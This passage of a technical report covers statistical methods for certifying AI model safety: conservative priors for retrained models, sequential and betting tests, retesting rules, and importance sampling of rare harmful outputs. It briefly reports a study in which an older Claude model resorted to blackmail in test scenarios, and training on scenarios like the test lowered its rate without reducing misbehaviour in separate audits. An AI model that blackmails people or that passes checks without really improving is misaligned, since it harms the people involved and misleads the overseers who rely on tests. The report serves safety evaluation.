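[(1 − δ) × g × (1 − g)ⁿ + δ × z × (1 − z)ⁿ] / [(1 − δ) × (1 − g)ⁿ + δ × (1 − z)ⁿ]

The worst value of z depends on the length of the test. Before any trials it is 1, meaning the model always fails. One trial without a failure rules that out, so the worst z becomes a rate high enough to do damage but low enough for the model to have plausibly passed every trial. The table shows the results for an assessor who is 90% sure that p is at most 1 in 10,000.

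| Clean trials | Worst value of z | Highest chance of failing the next trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10% |
| 10 | 9.4% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 0.11% | 0.014% |
| 10,000 | 0.020% | 0.010% |

Ten clean trials reduce the bound by a factor of 26. But no number of trials can bring it below 0.01%, because the assessor never claimed that p might be lower than g.

A prior that is the worst case for one claim may not be the worst case for another, as Salako and Muhammad stress. If the assessor wants the probability that p is below a limit L, where L is higher than g, the worst prior puts the doubt just above L. After n clean trials, that probability is at least

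(1 − δ) × (1 − g)ⁿ / [(1 − δ) × (1 − g)ⁿ + δ × (1 − L)ⁿ]

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies this to self-driving cars. A classical test needs 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that a car causes no more deaths per mile than human drivers do. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is 100 times safer than human drivers needs only 69 million miles. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. If the limit is a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the prior belief is that the rate is 1 in 100,000, the classical test needs 2,995 trials without a failure, the assessor who is 90% sure needs 755, and the one who is 10% sure needs about 5,190.

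Using so few beliefs can greatly increase the number of clean trials needed. Salako and Muhammad took a flat prior and kept only the probabilities it gives to three ranges of p, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. They asked how many clean trials would justify a 99% probability that the next 46 would also be clean. The full flat prior required 4,602, while the worst prior that matched it on the three ranges required 46,861. So most of the apparent strength of the first result came from the exact shape of the prior within those ranges, which an assessor would find hard to justify.

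### Why a small doubt outweighs A's record

Littlewood and colleagues extend the method to two systems by adding a confidence c that the new one is no worse than the old:

Pr(pB ≤ pA) = c

Suppose evaluators know pA exactly and have not tested B. If their belief is correct, pB is at most pA. If it is wrong, nothing they have assumed prevents B from failing every time. The expected value of pB is therefore at most

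c × pA + (1 − c) × 1 = 1 − (1 − pA) × c

If pA is 1 in 10,000 and c is 99%, the bound is 1.01%, about 100 times A's failure rate. The 1% doubt accounts for almost all of it. If A were ten times safer, the bound would fall only to 1.001%. To keep the bound within twice pA, the evaluators would have to reduce their doubt about the improvement to about 1 in 10,000. Even if they were certain, the bound would be no lower than pA, because a model that is no worse than A may still fail as often as A.

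A few tests of B quickly tighten the bound on its expected failure probability, because they rule out the possibility that B always fails. In another of the paper's scenarios, evaluators are 99% sure that pA is at most 0.1%. The table gives the bound for this scenario.

| Clean trials of B | c = 90% | c = 99% | c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |
| 10 | 0.51% | 0.17% | 0.14% |
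| 1,000 | 0.104% | 0.101% | 0.100% |
| 10,000 | 0.100% | 0.100% | 0.100% |

After 1,000 clean trials, the value of c hardly matters, but the bound stays at 0.1% however long testing continues. This is because the evaluators' beliefs don't rule out that A fails at exactly that rate and that B is exactly as bad as A.

They can get below this floor only by claiming more about A. If they give A a 50% chance of never failing, with c at 90%, then 10,000 clean trials of B reduce the bound to 0.0037%. Engineers might defend that belief about simple protection software they can verify, but hardly anyone could defend it about a language model. Alternatively, they can specify a full distribution for pA. With Beta(1, 1000) and c at 90%, the bound is 0.026% after 10,000 clean trials and 0.0135% after 100,000. More trials cannot bring it below 0.0105%, because A has only a 10% chance of being safer than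 that.

### Why A's distribution is too optimistic a prior for B

Littlewood and colleagues prove that, even if evaluators are certain that B is no worse than A, using their distribution for pA as the prior for pB is optimistic once B has completed some clean trials. In the paper's example, the distribution for pA is Beta(0.9, 900), which has a mean of 0.1%.

| Clean trials of B | Expected pB, using A's distribution as the prior | Expected pB in the worst case |
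|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1,000 | 0.047% | 0.050% |
| 10,000 | 0.0083% | 0.014% |
| 100,000 | 0.00089% | 0.0026% |

The two columns start out equal, but after 100,000 clean trials the worst-case figure is three times the other. A's distribution gives some probability to very high failure rates, which clean trials quickly rule out. In the worst case, B is as good as A when A is good. When A is bad, B is somewhat better, with a failure rate just low enough that B could plausibly pass every trial, so clean trials are slow to rule that rate out. The worst-case prior is more favourable to B before the test but leads to a worse conclusion after a clean test.

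### What can justify confidence in an improvement

Evaluators also need a reason for their value of c. Salako and colleagues distinguish several kinds of evidence, three of which concern changes to the system itself:

- **A better process:** Engineers built B to the same specification as A, but with methods that usually produce more reliable systems. B could still be an unusually poor result of the better process, or A an unusually good result of the worse one.
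- **Fixed defects:** B is A with some known faults removed. The confidence is limited by how often similar fixes have introduced new faults and made a system less reliable.
- **An added safeguard:** B is A plus an independent monitor that can step in. Every case on which B fails is then a case on which A would have failed too, so pB cannot be higher than pA unless the monitor itself causes trouble.

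These kinds of evidence support different mathematical claims. A better process supports only a claim about typical systems. If someone picked one system made by each process at random, the newer one would be no worse with probability c. Fixed defects and added safeguards can support the stronger claim that B is no worse than A with probability c, whatever A's true failure rate is. Evaluators may also have evidence for a third claim, that B is no worse than A and A meets a given limit.

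The difference matters because a long record for A changes which values of pA are plausible. Zhao and colleagues use the weakest statement, which gives only an overall probability that B is no worse than A. Suppose the old version of a self-driving car has driven the 69 million miles without a death. If we are certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same claim. If we are 99% confident, it needs about 19 million miles of its own, and if we are 80% confident, it needs about 170 million.

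The next table applies their formula to a model with a limit of 1 in 1,000. The evaluators start out 90% sure that pA is at most 1 in 100,000, and they want to be 95% sure that pB is below the limit.

| Clean trials of A | Clean trials needed on B if c = 80% | If c = 99% | If c = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,120 | 860 | 755 |
| 755 | 1,930 | 210 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 1,760 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | 11,800 | 8,500 | 0 |

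At 80% confidence, A's record saves few trials. B would need only 755 clean trials if the evaluators could justify the 90% belief for B without A's record.

In the last row, lengthening A's clean record eventually makes B harder to approve. The weak statement allows a prior in which the doubt about B applies exactly when A is almost perfect, and B's failure rate is then just above the limit. A million clean trials of A make it much more likely that A is almost perfect, and therefore that B is just above the limit. With c at 95%, Salako and colleagues find that A's record helps most at about 5.3/L clean trials, or 5,300 here. Beyond that point, more clean trials of A reduce the confidence in B.

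They also consider evaluators who have the same prior belief about both versions, for example that each has a 90% chance of meeting a strict target. If these evaluators are less than 90% sure that B is an improvement, that belief doesn't affect the result. It helps only if, before testing, they are more confident that B is an improvement than that B meets the target.

The third statement, which includes a limit on pA, gives the most confidence when A's record is moderately long. When the record is very long, a statement that applies c separately to different ranges of pA works better. Salako and colleagues warn that choosing whichever statement gives the best result would be "unethical and dangerous", and that the choice has to follow from the evidence.

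### Unconditional improvement

In *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (2022), Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini worked out the consequences of the strongest statement, which they call unconditional improvement: the probability that B is no worse than A is c, whatever the true value of pA. Under this assumption, high reliability in A is no longer a reason to doubt B, and more clean trials of A never reduce confidence in B.

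They derive a formula for the case in which A's clean record is extremely long. The probability that pB is below L, after n clean trials of B, is at least

c × (1 − g)ⁿ / [c × (1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c) × (1 − L)ⁿ]

This is the earlier formula for a single model, with c in place of 1 − δ. With A's record, evaluators can therefore use their confidence in the improvement instead of their confidence in B's own reliability. With the same limits as before, B needs about 1,570 clean trials if c is 80%, 755 if it is 90%, and none if it is 95% or higher. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that in that last case evaluators could, in theory, skip testing B.

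The older model's record helps most when B is new and helps less as B builds up its own record. *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini, 2024) finds a similar pattern when it adds a prior belief that the design may have no faults.

Even the strongest version does not show that B is safer than A. Salako and colleagues prove that, under unconditional improvement, A's clean trials leave the probability that pB ≤ pA unchanged at c. The evaluators assume how B compares with A and use that assumption to reach a conclusion about a fixed limit, so it would be circular for a developer to cite this kind of calculation as evidence that B is safer than A.

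The most recent extension concerns a system that stays the same while its surroundings change. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) consider a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so they assume 90% confidence that the car's failure rate is no higher in summer. They also assume an 80% chance, for each season, that the failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. After 200 failure-free summer trials, the probability that the car's summer failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 is at least 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter trials raises this lower bound to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer trials would.

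Beliefs about a new operating environment can be badly wrong. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, whose engineers reused a guidance component from Ariane 4, wrongly assuming that the new rocket would place no greater demands on it than the old one.

### Which arguments work for a retrained model

None of these papers analyzes the retraining of a language model, so applying their arguments to that case is an extrapolation. Zhao and colleagues do count a thoroughly retrained component as a significant new version, which may have a different failure rate. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao list retraining among the changes that make old evidence uncertain, but they leave changes to the system itself for future work.

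The argument for using A's record is strongest when the newer system is A with an added safeguard. Suppose a developer leaves A's weights unchanged and adds a filter that blocks harmful answers. The combined system can give a harmful answer only when A produces one and the filter misses it, so A's record remains relevant and unconditional improvement is a reasonable assumption. That assumption can still fail if an agent responds to a blocked action by trying a more dangerous route, or if the developer relaxes the model's own refusals because the filter is there. If the developer also retrains the model, the argument no longer holds, because the new model may fail on cases that A handled safely and the filter may miss some of those failures.

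Fixed defects are weaker evidence of improved safety in a model than in ordinary software. A programmer who repairs a fault can often show which parts of the program the repair affects, but fine-tuning a model to refuse a newly discovered jailbreak changes weights that also help produce its other answers. Even compressing a model can have wide effects, as in the Llama comparison by Kübler and colleagues. Claude Opus 5.5 was safer than its predecessor on some harms and less safe on others. A developer may therefore be able to justify a high c for the failures that the training targeted, but not for other kinds of harm.

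The argument from a better process depends on a track record that AI developers do not have. Suppose a developer has updated its models ten times with the same safety methods, and no update made the model worse. Littlewood and Strigini's rule for development methods puts c at 11/12, or 92%. If pA is 1 in 10,000, the bound on B's expected failure probability before testing is then about 8%. Raising c to 99% would take 98 successful updates in a row. The developer would also have to know that none of those updates had increased the rate of catastrophic failures, and that rate is hard to measure.

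Many new models are also meant to be more capable, and Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues point out that a change made to improve performance need not improve safety. This makes one of the worst-case priors, that B must be inadequate if A is extremely good, more realistic for AI than for the systems it came from. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this prior because experience would not usually support it. But A may never have given usable help with a biological weapon because it did not know enough biology. If B knows more, A's perfect record is weak evidence of how B will behave, and may even mean that nobody has yet tested the refusals B will depend on. Evaluators who want to use A's record should therefore check whether A refused a harmful task it could do or was unable to do it.

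A different approach is to measure how much the behaviour has changed. *Re-estimation of software reliability after maintenance* proposes updating the old version's reliability estimate by running both versions and estimating how often they behave differently. The old version serves as a reference, so people have to check fewer of the results by hand. The logic is simple, because pB can exceed pA by no more than the probability that B fails on a case where A does not:

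pB ≤ pA + Pr(B fails and A does not)

For language models, this could reduce the work of judging answers, but not the number of trials. If evaluators run both models on n cases and find no new failures by B, the rule of three limits the last term to about 3/n. If B had not failed at all, the same n cases would have limited pB itself to about 3/n without using A's record. The comparison is more useful when A has a known failure rate and B repeats some of A's failures, because evaluators can then look only for new ones. They would need a reliable way to pick out the differences that matter, since two language models rarely give the same answer word for word.

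## Deciding when to stop, and what to do after a failure

Most of the plans so far fix the number of trials before testing begins. In practice, evaluators see results as they arrive, and may stop early if the results are encouraging or run a few hundred more trials if they are disappointing.

### Why stopping at will breaks a fixed plan

A fixed plan controls the false-positive rate for a single look at the data, and each extra look adds another chance of a false positive. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated 20,000 trials of a reading app that had no effect. They checked each trial after every 10 pupils per group, up to 1,000, and stopped as soon as the P-value fell below 5%. This produced false positives in 37.6% of the trials. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who never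 stops checking is certain to get a false positive eventually.

The same is true of failure counts. Suppose A and B are equally safe, and an evaluator applies the one-sided conditional test after every failure, announcing that B is safer as soon as the P-value falls below 5%. By the time the two models have failed a total of 20 times, the chance of a false announcement is 9.9%.

Zero-failure tests are an exception: evaluators can check the results as often as they like, because nothing they see before the first failure lets them pass the model sooner. But restarting the count after a failure invalidates the test. A model that fails on 1% of trials will take about 1,900 trials on average to produce a run of 299 without a failure, so it will always pass eventually if evaluators keep restarting.

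One remedy is to plan the checks in advance and use a stricter threshold for each. In Patra and Jha's example, testing once halfway through at a P-value threshold of 0.5% and again at the end at 4.8% keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%.

### Wald's sequential test

In 1945, the statistician Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test, which decides after every trial whether to pass the system, reject it or continue. Evaluators choose an unacceptable failure rate, L, and a lower rate, G, that they would be happy with. They then track the likelihood ratio in favour of G, which starts at 1:

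- **After a clean trial:** multiply by (1 − G) / (1 − L)
- **After a failure:** multiply by G / L

The model passes if the ratio reaches 1/α and fails if it drops to β. This limits the chance of passing a model at L to α and the chance of rejecting a model at G to β. (Wald's own thresholds, (1 − β) / α and β / (1 − α), are slightly easier to reach but keep to the two limits only approximately.)

In this example, L = 1%, G = 0.1%, α = 5% and β = 10%. The model passes if the ratio reaches 20 and fails if it drops to 0.1. Each clean trial multiplies the ratio by 1.0091, and each failure divides it by 10. The table shows one run.

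| Trials | Result | Ratio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 200 | clean | 6.1 |
| 201 | failure | 0.61 |
| 202 to 401 | clean | 3.7 |
| 402 to 587 | clean | 20.1, so the model passes |

Without the failure, the model would have passed after 332 trials. A second failure within 55 trials of the first would have led to rejection.

With these settings, a model with a failure rate at the 1% limit passes 4.8% of the time, and one with a failure rate of 0.1% passes 96% of the time. The better model needs about 410 trials on average, while a fixed plan with similar power takes 628 trials and allows two failures. No other test with the same two error rates needs fewer trials on average at either of the two chosen failure rates. *A Simple Geometric Proof of the Optimality of the Sequential Probability Ratio* (2025) gives another proof of this result for coin tosses. The better model still needs more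 than 840 trials about 6% of the time, so evaluators usually set a maximum and allow for it when they calculate the error rates.

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) applies Wald's test to claims that a model cannot do something dangerous. A trial in which the model shows the capability counts against the claim. When the capability is absent, the procedure needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than a test with a fixed number of trials and the same guarantees. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also reanalyse published evaluations that reported no dangerous capability, and find that several widely cited ones had too few trials for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

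Sequential tests reject bad models early and save trials compared with longer plans that tolerate a failure or two. They cannot shorten a zero-failure test, which needs 299 trials without a failure for a 1% limit, whether or not it is sequential.

They also depend on independent trials. BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an international standard for factory inspection, advises classifying each item simply as conforming or not if one defect could cause others. The same reasoning supports treating an agent's whole task as one trial.

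### Testing by betting

Wald's test needs two failure rates and two thresholds. A newer family of methods, based on e-values, lets evaluators stop at any time and for any reason. An e-value is a non-negative number, calculated from the data, that averages at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true.

This is usually explained with a bettor who starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis on each trial, at odds that are fair if the hypothesis is true. If it is true, the bettor's expected wealth cannot exceed 1, however they choose their bets and when to quit. The chance of ever reaching 20 is therefore at most 1 in 20, since a higher chance would push the expected wealth above 1. Evaluators can check the total after every trial, reject the hypothesis if it reaches 20, and have at most a 5% chance of a false positive.

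Wald's ratio is a bet of this kind against the hypothesis that p is 1% or higher. If p is exactly 1%, the average multiplier in the example is 0.99 × 1.0091 + 0.01 × 0.1, which equals 1. If p is higher, the bettor loses money on average.

Evaluators can also bet on a comparison. They run A and B on equal numbers of trials and, at each failure, stake 80% of their current wealth on the failure being A's. A failure by A multiplies the wealth by 1.8, and a failure by B multiplies it by 0.2. If B is no safer than A, the bet does not increase their wealth on average. Starting from 1, the wealth reaches 20 after six failures by A and none by B, or after eight by A and one by B. The fixed conditional test requires five and seven failures by A, respectively, so being able to stop at any time requires one more failure by A in each case.

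The loss of statistical power can be larger. When Patra and Jha gave their reading app a small but real effect, a betting method detected it in 48% of studies by the time each group had 400 pupils. A test planned for exactly that size would have detected it about 81% of the time. In return, the betting method produced false positives only 2.2% of the time when the app had no effect.

Setting a maximum number of trials recovers some of the lost power. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) compares two robot control programs on pass-or-fail tasks, where people can often run only 10 to 60 trials. Its test, STEP, calculates in advance which pairs of success counts justify a decision after each trial. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, STEP makes no decision. It needed up to 32% fewer trials than the best earlier sequential methods,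 and the reduction was largest when the two programs were hard to tell apart.

Zhou and colleagues use betting for audits in which the auditor also chooses each case in light of the earlier results. They run two bets at once:

- **Against the model:** The hypothesis is that the model reaches a minimum score on every subgroup of cases above a certain size. Winning this bet shows that the model has a weak spot.
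- **Against the auditor:** The hypothesis is that the auditor's search will find a weak spot within a budget of m cases. Winning this bet means that the model has passed the audit.

The audit ends when either bet reaches 20. The chance of a false conclusion is at most 5%, however the auditor picks the cases. Zhou and colleagues also prove that no valid method can usefully declare a pass before the auditor has used all m cases in the budget.

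One test of the method used science questions and simulated models with a weakness in chemistry. An auditor who already knew the weak spot needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove that it existed. Another test used a real system that extracts facts about patients' social circumstances from clinical notes. The system was required to agree with human annotators 83% of the time. It agreed 88% of the time overall, but the rate ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and usually needed fewer notes than audits with a fixed sampling plan.

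Passing such an audit shows only that this auditor did not find a weak spot. Fixed audits often passed simulated models that had one, because the audits seldom tested the right place. Small numbers of cases were enough only because errors were common. When the goal is to show that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a bettor gains at most about 0.1% on each trial without a failure, and needs nearly 3,000 such trials to reach 20 times the starting stake.

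### When a failure appears midway

If B fails on trial 180 of a 299-trial zero-failure test, it has failed the test. The evaluators should first confirm that the failure is real and not a judge's mistake. Kaur calculates that if their procedure wrongly confirms 5% of harmless responses, a confirmed failure is 20 times as likely with a model that can produce the harm as with one that cannot. They then have three options.

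Testers can finish the plan after a failure. The model still fails the test, but the remaining trials show whether the failure was isolated, and the full count gives an upper bound on the failure rate. Finishing is essential if the cases are not in random order. Reactor tests motivated *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997). The engineers ran the cases in batches, one for each type of emergency, because this was convenient. Stopping at the first failure would have left whole types of emergency untested.

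Evaluators can extend the test after a failure, but only under a rule they wrote down before the test began. For a 1% limit, one possible rule passes a model after 321 clean trials. If the model fails exactly once in those 321, the test continues to 573 trials in total, and the model passes if it does not fail again. Under this rule, a model with a failure rate at the limit has a 5.0% chance of passing, and one with a failure rate of 0.1% has a 91% chance. Improvising an extension after the failure would raise the chance of passing a model at the limit above 5%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a paper on certifying agents from records with no successes at a dangerous task, makes the general point that a rule needs its own error calculation if it can also certify an agent after a success, or if evaluators choose it after seeing the results.

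The third option, which developers often prefer, is to fix the model and test it again.

### Patching and testing again

Retesting gives an unacceptable model more chances to pass. If each version's failure rate is exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Unacceptable versions are most likely to pass when their failure rates are close to the limit. If every version failed twice as often as the limit allows, the chance that at least one of ten would pass a 299-trial test is only about 2%.

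Evaluators can keep the total risk at 5% by dividing it among the attempts. They might allow 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous amount for each one after that. For a 1% limit on the failure rate, the first test then needs 368 trials without a failure, and each retest needs about 69 more than the last. This works for any number of attempts, provided that the developer reports all of them.

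Littlewood and Wright considered software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The requirement was 99% confidence that it would fail on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,602 trials without a failure, assuming a flat prior. If the software failed, engineers would have to remove the fault. One proposal was to then treat the repaired software as new and repeat the same test. This ignores the failure, which is evidence against the software's reliability, especially if it came early. The proposal seems cautious only because it also gives no credit for the successful trials before the failure.

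Littlewood and Wright instead count all trials and failures so far. With one failure, the software needs 6,635 trials in total, and with two it needs 8,402. They also consider requiring a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed. This takes the same 4,602 trials if there are no failures, but 9,229 with one failure and 13,855 with two. The number roughly doubles after the first failure because that failure doubles the expected failure rate, from about 1/n to 2/n. The table shows how many further clean trials the repaired software needs under each rule.

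| First failure on trial | Repeat the same test | 99% sure that p is below 1 in 1,000 | 99% sure of 46 more successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,602 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 4,602 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

Littlewood and Wright prefer the rule in the last column because it makes the retest longer than the original test no matter how late the failure occurs. Under the rule in the third column, a late failure shortens the retest.

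Both of their rules assume that the repair left the failure rate unchanged. This is pessimistic if the repair worked but optimistic if it introduced a new fault. An evaluator can therefore count a model's clean trials from before retraining towards the new version only with separate evidence that retraining did not make it worse. Without that evidence, the evaluator could ignore those trials but still count the failure, which gives the numbers in the table's first row.

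The retest also needs new cases, because a patched model that passes the same test, or a close copy of it, may have learned little more than how to pass. *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, describes training an older Claude model on scenarios much like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas, where it could, for example, resort to blackmail. Its rate of misbehaviour on the test fell from 22% to 15%. Training on better-reasoned responses lowered the rate to about 3%, and more data lowered it to about 1%. But training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such fixes make misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

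### Several harm categories or several candidates

Testing many categories of harm creates the same problem as retrying. Suppose a developer tests ten categories and reports only those B passes. If B is exactly at the limit in all ten and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false claim is again 40%. With 20 categories, it is 64%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive it for dangerous capabilities. The table shows the correction applied to a zero-failure test with a 1% limit and to the one-sided conditional test.

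| Number of claims | Clean trials needed for each | Failures A must have if B has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 5 |
| 5 | 459 | 7 |
| 10 | 528 | 8 |
| 20 | 597 | 9 |
| 100 | 757 | 11 |

The correction adds few trials per category because the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of claims. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a correction based on Simes's test, which compares the i-th smallest of m P-values with i × α / m. It is less strict but requires some assumptions about how the results depend on each other. On its own, it can show that at least one of the capabilities is below the limit, but not which one. Other methods control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. That may be acceptable for screening, but a known share of false safety claims is usually unacceptable in a release decision.

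No correction for multiple tests is needed if B must pass in every category to be released, because if B is unacceptable in any category, it has at most a 5% chance of passing that category's test. But this rule makes it more likely that a developer will have an acceptable model rejected. A model with a failure rate of 0.1% in each of ten categories has a 74% chance of passing each 299-trial test but only a 5% chance of passing all ten.

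A developer who tests several candidate models and releases the best one also needs a correction, since each candidate is another attempt. The winner's measured failure rate will also be too low. If ten candidates all fail on 1% of trials and each completes 300, the best will average only 0.7 failures, which looks like a rate of 0.24%. The developer can apply the Bonferroni correction to all ten candidates, or use the first results only to choose a winner and then test it on 299 new trials. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes a more flexible method for choosing among model configurations. For each configuration, it runs a separate bet against the hypothesis that the risk is above the limit. Testers can then run most of their trials on the promising configurations, but each bet has to meet a threshold that accounts for the number of candidates.

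## Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

In the tests described so far, evaluators wait for a model to fail at its natural rate, and no stopping rule makes rare failures happen sooner. If evaluators can make failures more common by a known factor, they can count more of them and then correct for that factor. Analysts in finance and manufacturing already estimate the probability of rare events this way, and in 2025 and 2026 researchers adapted several such methods to language models.

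### Importance sampling

Importance sampling means sampling from a distribution in which failures are commoner, then reweighting the results to recover the original failure probability. For a language model, evaluators sample answers from an altered version that fails more often. They estimate the original model's failure probability as

estimate of p = (1/n) × Σ P(x) / Q(x)

where n is the number of answers sampled and the sum runs over the answers that are failures. P(x) is the chance that the original model produces answer x, and Q(x) is the chance that the altered version does. Evaluators can calculate both if they have access to the model's output probabilities. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and assigns each a probability, and the chance of a whole answer is the product of these.

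Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some request 0.1% of the time. When it does, it usually refuses first and then answers anyway, but occasionally it answers outright. The table shows two altered versions of the model, each of which gives a harmful answer about half the time. Each altered version changes the chance of every answer within a row by the same factor.

| Kind of failure | Original model | Version 1 | Weight P/Q | Version 2 | Weight P/Q |
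|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers outright | 0.01% | 5% | 0.002 | 50% | 0.0002 |
| Refuses, then answers | 0.09% | 45% | 0.002 | 0.001% | 90 |

With version 1, a sample of 100 answers contains about 50 failures, each with a weight of 0.002. The estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.1%, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 answers to be as accurate.

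Version 2 also produces about 50 failures in 100 answers, but almost all of them are outright answers, so the estimate is usually 0.01%, ten times too low. About once in a thousand samples of this size, a single answer of the other kind appears, and its weight of 90 raises the estimate to 90%. The average over many repetitions is still exactly 0.1%, so the method is unbiased, but an evaluator who runs it once will nearly always conclude that the model is ten times safer than it is.

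Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the altered version's failure rate,

(relative standard error)² = (1/n) × [(1 − r) / r + D / r]

D is zero if the altered version makes every harmful answer more likely by the same factor, and it grows as the factors diverge. For version 1, r is 0.5 and D is 0, so the bracket equals 1. For version 2, D is about 40,500 and the bracket is about 81,000. The bracket is 999 for ordinary sampling, which uses no altered version, so version 2 needs 81 times as many samples as ordinary sampling.

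Evaluators cannot rely on the sample to warn them. The usual check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted observations that would carry the same information:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The check gives 50 for the 50 failures from either version, because all the observed weights are equal. It can only detect uneven weights among failures that have occurred. Yang and colleagues warn that its value can stay high while the altered version misses whole groups of failures.

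Long outputs make the weights harder to control because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. If the original model were 1% more likely than the altered version to choose each token of a 1,000-token answer, that answer would have a weight of about 21,000. An agent's task can be many times longer.

### Harmful answers that appear only after thousands of samples

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often models that seem safe give harmful answers under ordinary sampling. They gave five open models 313 harmful queries, without any jailbreak, and sampled 10,000 answers per query from each model. The table compares these results with those from a single answer per query, where the model always chose the most probable next token.

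| Model | Queries with a harmful answer, one answer each | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The safety ranking of two models changed with the number of samples. With a few samples per query, Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to fewer queries than Qwen2.5 7B, but with 1,000 samples per query, it gave harmful answers to more. A comparison using only a few samples would therefore have favoured Llama, the model more likely to give a harmful answer to a user who keeps retrying. This ranking counts queries that drew at least one harmful answer, so it may not match a ranking by the share of answers that are harmful.

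Judge errors could also affect these figures. If a judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of queries even if the model never failed. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge, another language model, can make mistakes.

They then estimated the same probabilities by importance sampling, using altered versions of each model. The results generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000, although 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no failure. The method also worked for estimating how often models flattered users or invented facts in answers to innocent questions, and it helped most where these behaviors were rare.

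To avoid missing failures, they blended the altered version with the original, so that every answer the original can give remains possible. This guarantees that the estimate is right on average, but a possible answer may still be too rare to appear in the sample. The estimates are also hard to check against ordinary sampling when failures are rare. One failure in 10,000 answers is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800, so matching that result is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

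Each estimate applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the queries in 25 ways each, without trying to elicit harmful answers. For one query about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on much rarer events, choosing ones whose true probability they could calculate. Most of their 319 events were of the form "this particular token appears somewhere in the output". A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so they could use each ordinary run to estimate how likely the chosen token was to appear, even if it never did. This let them estimate reference probabilities as low as about 1 in a billion, with errors of around 1%.

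Their method trains the altered version to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original model. They measured how many samples were needed for 95% of repeated estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the true probability. For outputs of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, this took about 1,100 samples, compared with 92 million using ordinary sampling. Training takes a lot of computing time, but even with that included, the method cut total computing time for events in this range by an average factor of more than 800.

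The method saved much less compute for events that required three tokens to appear. When the tokens had to appear in a set order, it used 1/35 as much compute as ordinary sampling for an event with a probability of about 1 in 800,000. For an event with a probability of about 1 in 10,000, it used more than twice as much, because training took more compute than the reduced sampling saved. When the three tokens could appear in any order, the method reduced compute by at most a factor of 11.

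The tests used two small models, GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and events that a computer can check exactly. Catastrophic actions by an agent are harder to define, and there is no known true rate to compare an estimate with. Evaluators also have to supply a measure that guides the training towards the failure. If that measure overlooks one way of failing, the altered version may fail that way less often than the original, as version 2 did in the example.

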